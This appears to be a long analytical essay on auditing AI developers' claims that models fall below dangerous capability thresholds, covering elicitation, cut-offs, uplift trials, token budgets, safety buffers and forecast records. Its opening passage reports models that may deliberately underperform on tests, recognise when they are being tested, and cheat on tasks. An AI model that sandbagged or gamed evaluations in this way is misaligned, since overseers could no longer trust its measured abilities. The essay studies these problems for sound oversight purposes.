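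Models may also deliberately underperform or recognise what kind of test they are taking. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly good at recognising tests. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to search the model's written reasoning for signs of holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this search helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The checklist takes little effort and supports the elicitation premise, but it depends on the developer answering fully and honestly.

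Thorough testing takes a lot of time, and developers work to tight release schedules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each software task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Staff then check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough computing budget to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer may have good reasons to do less, but it should then say how much effort it made and draw a weaker conclusion from a low score.

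### The cut-off score

If a developer chooses its cut-off after seeing the results, it can explain away almost any score. The best evidence that it chose the cut-off beforehand is a record of it dated before the tests, preferably held by someone outside the company. The record should also list which tests will count towards the decision, because otherwise the developer can drop the ones that go badly.

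Stein-Perlman gives an example of a test whose status became unclear. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic did not mention this and said only that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic may have had a reason to start relying on the test again, and a reviewer should ask what it was, as a financial auditor would.

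Tests differ in quality and may point in different directions, so developers have some reason when they object, as they sometimes do, that their verdict cannot be reduced to a score. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, faces a similar problem when scoring safety documents in eight categories, and warns against treating the total as mathematically exact. A committee that uses judgement can still write down in advance what would change its mind. It might decide, for example, to treat the model as above the threshold if novices using it perform as well as trained scientists on two of three practical tests, unless it can explain the result in writing.

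Even a cut-off fixed in advance may be set at the wrong level. Suppose a developer sets it at 80% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its model scores 70%. If human experts average 40%, the model is much better than the average expert at whatever the test measures. The developer then has to explain why a novice with that kind of help would still fail, and why that would change if the model scored 80%.

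Stein-Perlman found this sort of explanation missing from the biology claims for three models in 2025. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which put o3 just below the High threshold. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, and it matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain why a model with these results could not give a novice meaningful help, or say what results would have changed its conclusion.

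Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get users through the main bottlenecks. It mentioned open-ended testing but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought even a model stronger than an expert would be safe.

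Anthropic thought that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but placed Claude Sonnet 4 below the threshold. Its report gave cut-offs for many tests, mostly without explaining what they meant or which ones determined the conclusion, and Stein-Perlman considered at least two of them absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This does little to show that Sonnet 4 is below the threshold, because both models could be above it.

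These faults in the published reasoning do not show that any of the three models was dangerous, and the companies may have had better reasons that they kept private. One reader of the critique defended high cut-offs by arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited practical use. That could be a good argument, but the developer would need to make it and show that these limits would stop a novice who asks for help one step at a time.

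Biology raises a further difficulty, because publishing the details of a test could help someone make a weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports, show those details to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Much of what Stein-Perlman wanted to know is not sensitive. An attacker learns very little from hearing that experts average 40% on an unpublished test and that a score of 60% would have led to stronger safeguards.

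### From one test to the next

Even if the first five premises hold, the developer needs a reason to think the model will stay below the threshold until the next test. For a released model, that reason could come from regular retesting with the latest tools, or from limits on how far customers can train the model.

To anticipate dangerous abilities in models that do not exist yet, developers usually look for simpler abilities that should appear first, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they see them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the simpler abilities do appear first, and if the gap is long enough for a test to take place before the dangerous ability appears. Nobody can reliably predict the size of that gap. Developers also have to track everything that improves models, including data and training methods as well as computing power. A good forecasting record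 would increase confidence in a developer's predictions, but developers have few past models to build one on.

Capability can increase a lot from one model to the next. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Both figures are rough, but a developer that had assumed modest progress between those two models would probably have been wrong.

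Reviewers should also check whether equal steps on a scale represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with length, but outside that range it rises fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer fits a trend to progress within the easier range, its forecast for longer tasks may be too high.

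### Reports and audits since 2025

Some of the companies' reasoning had become easier to follow by 2026. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, readers could compare the attacks in its report with the wording of the threshold. But OpenAI was claiming that the model was above the threshold, which is easier to support than a claim that a model is below it. A few clear successes can show that a model has an ability, whereas a developer who says the ability is absent has to explain why failing to find it is good evidence of that.

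Anthropic did claim in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated AI research, but it admitted that the question was becoming more subjective, so readers could tell that the verdict was not clear-cut. Subjective evidence, such as a survey of the developer's own staff, is also hard for outsiders to check. Neither this case nor the Astra case concerns biology or Google DeepMind, so they are only weak evidence that the companies have fixed the faults in their 2025 reports.

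Wider audits suggest that missing detail is still a common problem. *From Claim to Check*, a small 2026 audit by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could verify each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

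Each of these problems would make a below-threshold claim harder to check. A reader cannot tell what the cut-off means if the wording is vague, or how good the elicitation was if the procedure is incomplete. However, a claim that outsiders cannot verify can still be true. The 21% figure also covers claims about performance and reliability as well as safety, and Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept.

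Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined a larger set of 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model descriptions and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. About 38% of all the claims were well supported, compared with 26% of the safety claims. Many of these documents are probably less detailed than a frontier developer's safety report, so the percentages may not apply to such reports. It is more relevant here that safety claims had the weakest support, because a claim that a model is below a dangerous capability threshold is a safety claim.

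### What a full report would contain

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, turns these complaints into a checklist. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological dangers. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some criteria are alternatives, since a developer that uses human graders has different things to report from one that uses an AI grader.

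| Premise | What a report should include under STREAM | What readers may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer considered the right dangers | The capability and the route to harm that each test is relevant to | Whether the developer overlooked another route |
| The tests track the capability | An example question and answer, the number and type of questions, how graders marked them, and how people performed | Whether a model that fails the test could still help with the real task |
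| Elicitation was good enough | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether a more determined user would get further |
| The score was below a line fixed in advance | Any results that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong | Whether it quietly dropped other tests |
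| The line matches the threshold | How the results support the overall conclusion, and any notable disagreements about them | Whether the experts who agreed were right |
| Little will change before the next test | Predictions of performance in the near future | Whether those predictions are any good |

The report should also say how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues worry that staff who assess models under intense time pressure will make mistakes. If staff had two days to interpret dozens of tests, a reader has reason to check the conclusion more carefully.

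STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a poor test, though readers would then have a better chance of noticing its flaws. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes a complementary format that covers the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing power and data available to the evaluators and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. This would help readers distinguish a model that failed after its testers made a serious effort from one whose testers ran out of time.

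A developer's promise to publish its results may fall well short of these standards. Samadi gave the public disclosure section of OpenAI's framework two points out of four for evidence about capabilities. In that section, OpenAI promises to release capability evaluations for major deployments but does not set out the methods or elicitation details that would let a reader judge them.

### When models pass almost everything

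Once a model passes nearly all of a test, even perfectly reported results no longer support the claim that it is below the threshold. A model that scores 30% clearly lacks some of the abilities the test requires, but one that scores 98% has most of them, and the test cannot show how much more it could do. This problem, called saturation, removes the developer's evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability.

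METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The data show this length fairly clearly if the model fails many of the long tasks, but if it passes most of them, the crossing point depends on a handful of the hardest tasks or lies beyond them.

Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. If a developer had decided that a model would become dangerous at 40 hours, the best estimate would put Opus 4.6 well below that threshold, but the interval would extend well above it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

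In METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not find any of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

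Tasks that models still fail make it possible to set upper limits again, but scoring them can require judgment. A program can check whether code works, while a person has to decide whether an evaluation is well designed, and another person might disagree. The time humans need for very long tasks is also more often estimated than measured.

The reviewer must also recheck what a model's failure on a task rules out. A model that cannot design a useful evaluation probably could not replace all of Anthropic's researchers, but it might still bring Anthropic to its acceleration threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. People could supply the judgement while models did most of the coding and ran the experiments.

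Harder tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. A large developer can afford this, but if models keep improving as fast as they did in early 2026, the new tasks could become too easy within months and the developer may have to pay for replacements.

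Another option is to measure how much people achieve with a model's help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. As models improve, a study like this can keep distinguishing between them for longer than a pass-or-fail test can, because a good script can still be made faster. But the pilot used a single task and did not compare either model with using no AI. A developer would need that comparison before using such a study to support a claim that its model is below a threshold.

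If a model passes all of its developer's dangerous capability tests, the developer can no longer cite low scores as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Unless the developer has other good evidence that the model's ability is limited, it should say that the model may have crossed the threshold and add safeguards while it looks for more evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

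## How much would have to change to reverse the conclusion

A reviewer who finds a weak premise in a developer's argument still has to work out whether it could change the conclusion. If a model scored 10% on a test where 80% would be alarming, better prompting would probably not change the verdict, but it might if the model scored 75%. Reviewers can tell these cases apart with sensitivity analysis. They vary each assumption, as the auditor did with the bank's default and loss rates, and look for the break-even value at which the below-threshold claim would become false.

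### Finding the break-even values

The reviewer starts by writing the estimate as a function of its inputs, y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where y is the estimated capability and each x is something the developer measured or assumed, such as how well people do without the model or how much a determined user could gain from better tools. The claim holds as long as y is below T, the level of concern.

The reviewer then changes one assumption at a time, keeping the others at the developer's values, until y reaches T. The reviewer compares this break-even value with the evidence. For example, a claim might fail only if users get ten times as much out of a model as the testers did. If nobody has recorded more than a threefold gain, that assumption is fairly safe.

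Next, the reviewer changes several assumptions together, because a few small errors can combine into a large one. When an estimate multiplies its assumptions, as many do and as the bank's expected loss did, the reviewer can divide T by y to get a margin, M. The model reaches the level of concern if correcting the assumptions would multiply the estimate by M in total. A model at half the level of concern has a margin of 2. One error that doubled the estimate would use that up, and so would three errors that each raised it by 26% (1.26³ ≈ 2). The reviewer reports the smallest plausible change, to one assumption or several, that puts the model over the level of concern.

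### A trial with 8 to 10 people in each group

In 2025, Anthropic tested how much its Claude 4 models helped people plan a biological attack. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released with the models, reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4.

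Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each assisted group's average by the control group's, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 and significantly higher at 5 or more. Opus 4's result was too close to 2.8 for Anthropic to rule out danger, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

Sonnet 4's group would have reached 2.8 times the control group's average if it had averaged 70% instead of 42%, or if the control group had averaged 15% instead of 25%. Opus 4's group would have reached it with an average of 70% instead of 63%, or with a control average of 22.5%. In a control group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have reduced the control average to 22.5%.

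Another set of volunteers could easily have produced a difference that small. To see how much the ratio might vary by chance, let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of the assisted and control groups, and SE₁ and SE₀ their standard errors, which measure how much each average would typically vary if Anthropic repeated the trial with new people. The uplift ratio is R = m₁/m₀, and the standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately

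SE(ln R) ≈ √((SE₁/m₁)² + (SE₀/m₀)²)

The 95% interval runs from R divided by e^(1.96 × SE(ln R)) to R multiplied by the same number.

Anthropic does not define "±" in its account of the trial. If it means the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores, then with nine people per group the standard error for both Opus 4 and the control group is 13/√9 ≈ 4.33 points. SE(ln R) is then √((4.33/63)² + (4.33/25)²) ≈ 0.186, and the interval runs from 2.52 ÷ 1.44 to 2.52 × 1.44, or roughly 1.7 to 3.6. Other meanings of "±" give wider intervals.

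| Possible meaning of "±" | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 on every reading of "±", so Anthropic was right not to rule out danger on this evidence. For Sonnet 4, the answer depends on what "±" means. It is unlikely to mean the standard error, which would imply a standard deviation of 39 points in a control group that averaged 25%. If scores run from 0 to 100%, most people would then have scored near zero and a few near 100%. The other two readings are both plausible, and the interval includes 2.8 under only one of them. Anthropic could resolve this by stating what "±" means.

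The same figures give a rough probability that each model's true uplift was above 2.8. If the reviewer had no prior view about the uplift, the probability is 29% to 36% for Opus 4 on the two plausible readings, and 0.4% to 4% for Sonnet 4. If safeguards were worthwhile above a 10% chance of danger, as in the invented example earlier, they would be justified for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. These probabilities account only for chance variation in who took part, and the formula somewhat understates even that in groups this small.

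Larger trials reduce this kind of doubt. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. If the Sonnet 4 trial had used groups of that size and found the same averages and spreads, its interval would end at about 2 on either plausible reading.

### Errors that a larger trial would not fix

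The grading also affected the result. The Claude Sonnet 3.7 system card had reported an uplift of about 2.1 from a similar trial. After Deloitte updated its rubric, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53, yet Anthropic kept 2.8 as the limit of acceptable risk. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.68, so it would have to be about 1.67 times as high to reach that limit. If the old rubric would have raised it by the same factor as Sonnet 3.7's, about 1.37, a further increase of about 21% would have brought it to 2.8. Some further increase is plausible, because Anthropic had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the final one.

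That combined change is fairly small, but it reverses the conclusion only if the old rubric was the better one. If Deloitte corrected real mistakes, the reviewer has no reason to undo the corrections, and Sonnet 4's uplift would have to rise by 67%. The reviewer should ask what changed in the rubric and why the 2.8 limit still applied afterwards.

Calculating break-even values can also reveal a limit that no result could reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that an uplift of 5 over a control score of 25% would require a score of 125%. Unless the rubric allows scores above 100%, the highest possible uplift in this trial was 4. Anthropic offered an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the assisted group would have needed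 to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggest it might mean the gain divided by the assisted group's score, in which case 0.8 is equivalent to an uplift of 5.

Finally, the assumption that a written plan indicates the ability to produce a weapon could be wrong in either direction. A real attacker could spend months on the task instead of two days, so the trial may understate the danger. But practical obstacles could also make the model less useful than the plans suggest. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. A larger randomised trial in a real laboratory later found that models from mid-2025 gave novices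 only a modest benefit on complex procedures. The reviewer should therefore try values that lower the estimate as well as values that raise it.

### How much better elicitation can raise a score

Elicitation is usually the first assumption to vary because it affects nearly every test, and improving it can raise scores by more than the difference between one model and the next.

An early example comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that METR introduced in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*. Anthropic ran a modified version of four of the tasks, on a scale where 0 is the solution the model starts with and 1 is an expert's solution. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test, while METR had got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. Anthropic scored its next model, Sonnet 3.7,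 at 0.24. The gap between the two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason for it. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was about 2.4 times Anthropic's. Applying the same factor to Sonnet 3.7 would raise its score from 0.24 to 0.58, but it would have needed a factor of about 4.2 to match an expert. Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below human performance would therefore still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

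This is now out of date, because newer models score close to the maximum on the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's records and counts each attempt as either a success or a failure, lists a score of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The most systematic recent measurements of how more computing time affects models' performance come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. They also let the models answer more than once and summarise earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the study's limit.

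| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
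| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A reviewer therefore cannot add the same allowance to every score. The gains on the first two tests also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so a determined user might gain more.

Models get much better at hacking when they can use more tokens. All ten models that AISI tested on a set of 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at its limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on longer simulated attacks by up to 59%, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. No model completed one of those attacks, The Last Ones, which takes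 a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A developer that stopped its test at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for even the most capable of these models.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tests. This lets a reviewer estimate a break-even budget. If a model scores S₀ with a budget of B₀ tokens, and each doubling adds g points, it reaches a cut-off score T at a budget of

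B = B₀ × 2^((T − S₀)/g)

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, each doubling adds 5 points, and the developer's cut-off is 60%. The model needs four doublings, or 40 million tokens per task, to reach the cut-off. At $5 per million tokens, this break-even budget is $200 per task. Any serious attacker could afford that, so the original score gives little reassurance. If the break-even budget were $50 million per task, the developer would have a much better argument that only wealthy states and companies could reach the cut-off. The formula is less reliable far beyond the budgets that anyone has tested, because the gains may level off.

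AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, so that its results stay comparable, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, removing the limit would push success rates so high that AISI could no longer calculate reliable time horizons. The limit is therefore suitable for tracking trends, but a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs a larger budget.

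Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts, as Stein-Perlman describes. Extra attempts help less when a user cannot tell which one worked. Anthropic therefore relied on Opus 4's average of 0.45 on a set of difficult biology questions, rather than the 0.81 it would have scored if only the best of 30 answers to each question had counted. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when models learned whether each one was correct, but only 9 when they did not.

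**Better tools and further training.** A new scaffold can have a large effect that is hard to predict. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Other models gained far less, and Opus 4.1 did worse. Gains from further training are harder to estimate. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR could not confidently say how capable the model would become with much more elicitation, such as training it to act independently. A developer that lets customers train its models, or publishes the weights, should therefore measure this gain directly instead of using a figure from studies of prompting or token budgets.

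### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a margin below a threshold that allows for gains after testing. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of T, and its score could plausibly rise by up to G before the next test. The developer should then act once the model scores T − G. G has to include gains from better prompts and tools, larger token budgets, and any further training by the developer or its customers.

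Companies have often expressed these margins in terms of the computing power used in training, as Anthropic did with its original sixfold buffer. A buffer has to cover the progress made between tests, so its size depends on how often a company tests. Google DeepMind once aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but Ho and Berg could not find comparable numbers in its updated framework. A buffer based on training compute also misses some important changes. Giving a finished model ten times as many tokens leaves its effective compute unchanged, but raised the average FrontierMath score by almost 12 points.

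A buffer can also be a range of test scores. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability and scores above 80% as a sign that the model had it. Scores in between required further evaluation. Counting several attempts, Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other. Anthropic correctly said that the model remained below 80%, but both scores were above 50%, so they could not rule out the ability. The claim that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold had to rest on other evidence, such as the planning trial and expert probing.

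Anthropic was more cautious with Opus 4. The model's uplift of 2.53 was about 10% below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic added safeguards anyway. In effect, it used a buffer of at least 10%, although it had not published one for that trial. A buffer protects people only if the developer acts when a score falls inside it.

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer's buffer is large enough by retesting older models with newer tools and larger budgets, then comparing the gains with the buffer. Suppose five older models gained 4, 6, 9, 12 and 31 points. A 10-point buffer would have been too small for two of them, and a 15-point buffer too small for one. Five models are too few to show how often large gains occur, so the reviewer should also find out what caused the 31-point gain. If it came from a scaffold that anyone can use with the next model, the buffer should cover it.

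Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores with large budgets, partly because they can solve harder tasks. A test with a small budget may miss more of a newer model's ability than of an older one's, so a buffer that was large enough for last year's models could be too small for this year's.

Outsiders can do some of this retesting on public benchmarks with released models, but the models' refusals may hide dangerous abilities, and the developer's own tests are often private. Outsiders also need permission to train the model if they want to measure gains from training. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access and more time would help evaluators find abilities they would otherwise miss.

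### Disputes about the ranges

A developer can make almost any claim look robust by testing it against a narrow range. If it assumes that better elicitation could raise a score by at most 10%, few verdicts will change. Break-even values make this harder to hide because they don't depend on the developer's choice of range. If a claim would fail once elicitation raised the result by a factor of 1.7, readers can compare that with the factor of 2.4 in the RE-Bench case. Developers should also base their ranges on recorded gains, write them down before testing, and explain why they left out any larger observed gain.

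Changing one assumption at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is when several assumptions tend to change together. A well-funded group could have better tools, larger token budgets and more skilled staff at once, and these advantages can reinforce each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger token budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right, compared with 8.3 when they did not. The two Claude 4 results were also linked, because Anthropic compared both models with the same control group. If that group happened to do unusually well, the trial understated the uplift from both models.

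Combining every worst case can also exaggerate the danger, since some gains overlap or compete. A fixed budget covers one long attempt or ten short ones, but not ten long ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models in the AISI study did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget across ten attempts. The reviewer can avoid impossible combinations by describing particular users, such as a novice with $1,000 or a criminal group with $1 million and good programmers, and setting the assumptions to fit each one.

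If a reviewer makes the ranges wide enough, no model will count as below a threshold. The reviewer therefore needs evidence for each end of a range, as ISA 540 requires of a financial auditor. A claim can still hold under generous ranges, as it did for Sonnet 3.7 because of the RE-Bench gap. But for Opus 4, ordinary variation among nine volunteers was enough to reach the limit, and rejecting wide ranges would not have made that result any more certain. Anthropic could have run a larger trial to narrow the range, but it had good reason to keep the extra safeguards until it had the results.

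## Comparing earlier forecasts with what happened

Comparing a developer's past forecasts with what happened shows which errors it has made, including ones a reviewer might not think to test in a sensitivity analysis. The bank's auditor learned in the same way, from earlier provisions, that the bank tended to guess too low. This kind of review takes more work in AI because nobody keeps a record of dangerous capabilities, and companies often phrase their forecasts so loosely that almost any outcome would fit.

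### How to build the record

For each forecast, the reviewer writes down its exact wording and date, what would count as right or wrong, what happened later, and what the developer could have known at the time. The reviewer should decide what counts as right or wrong before looking up the outcome. Otherwise it is easy to read a vague forecast generously if the developer did well and harshly if it did badly.

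OpenAI's February 2025 biology forecast shows how much depends on these choices. OpenAI had just released deep research, a web-searching agent running on an early version of its o3 model. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Models that could give such help would be rated High under its safety framework, and OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

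In April, OpenAI rated the finished o3 below High. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can also operate a browser and run code. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, and Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI was treating the model as High. About five months had passed since the forecast, so whether OpenAI was right depends on whether "the near future" means three months or six.

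A company can treat a model as High because it has found the dangerous ability or because it cannot rule the ability out. A reviewer should therefore record both when the company began to act as if a model had crossed the threshold and when someone showed that it had. OpenAI's forecast came true in the first sense, but its decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High does not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold.

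The reviewer also has to check that the threshold stayed the same. OpenAI made its forecast under the first version of its framework and rated ChatGPT agent under the second. Both versions describe High in terms of meaningful help to novices with known biological threats, so this comparison is fair.

Finally, the reviewer asks what the developer knew when it made the forecast, because ISA 540's rule against using hindsight to condemn reasonable judgements applies here. Suppose a developer predicts that no model will cross a threshold for six months, and in the fourth month its researchers discover a training method that gets a model across it. The forecast was wrong, but the process behind it may have been sound. The process was at fault if the developer already had a stronger model in training and left it out of the forecast.

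Judging whether a wrong forecast was also careless usually takes internal documents, such as test results the developer had not published, a list of the models it was training, and any objections from its staff. An outsider with only public documents can often show that a forecast was wrong, but seldom that it was careless.

### What developers expected, and what followed

System cards are good sources for such a record because they are dated and include a verdict on each threshold. Google's entries in the table below come mainly from the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's first High rating for hacking is in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Two entries come from Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how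 the August report that followed it revised parts of its assessment.

| Who and when | Forecast or claim | What happened | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | "Substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with them, as a precaution | Fits the warning, but no confirmed crossing |
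| OpenAI, February 2025 | Models will reach High for biology "in the near future" | It treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 | Right if "near" means six months |
| Google, May 2025 | Models may reach a critical level for help with cyberattacks "in the foreseeable future" | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in early 2026, was still below it | Open, because the forecast has no end date |
| Google, May 2025 | Models developed before the next regular tests are unlikely to reach any other critical level | In August 2025 it could not say whether Deep Think had reached one for weapons | In doubt |
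| OpenAI, November 2025 | Models will reach High for hacking "in the near future" | It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 | Right on most readings |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex is below High for hacking | The next Codex model had similar scores on two of three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High | Not withdrawn, but a close call |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons | By August its models might give such groups significant help, and it had changed the threshold | Depends on the model and the wording |
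| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk from known chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible" | In August it corrected this to "low" | Withdrawn, because an input was wrong |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical for hacking | On 1 September it concluded that Astra was | Suspicion confirmed |

These are selected cases, so nobody should calculate a success rate from them. To calculate one, a reviewer would need a selection rule such as "every statement about a threshold in every system card from 2025", which would bring in many uneventful verdicts. The reviewer should also leave out forecasts that a company reports only after the results are known. Google wrote in May 2025 that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 would stay below the critical levels. This statement appeared alongside the results for Gemini 2.5, so the forecast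 should count only if Google can produce an earlier document that contains it.

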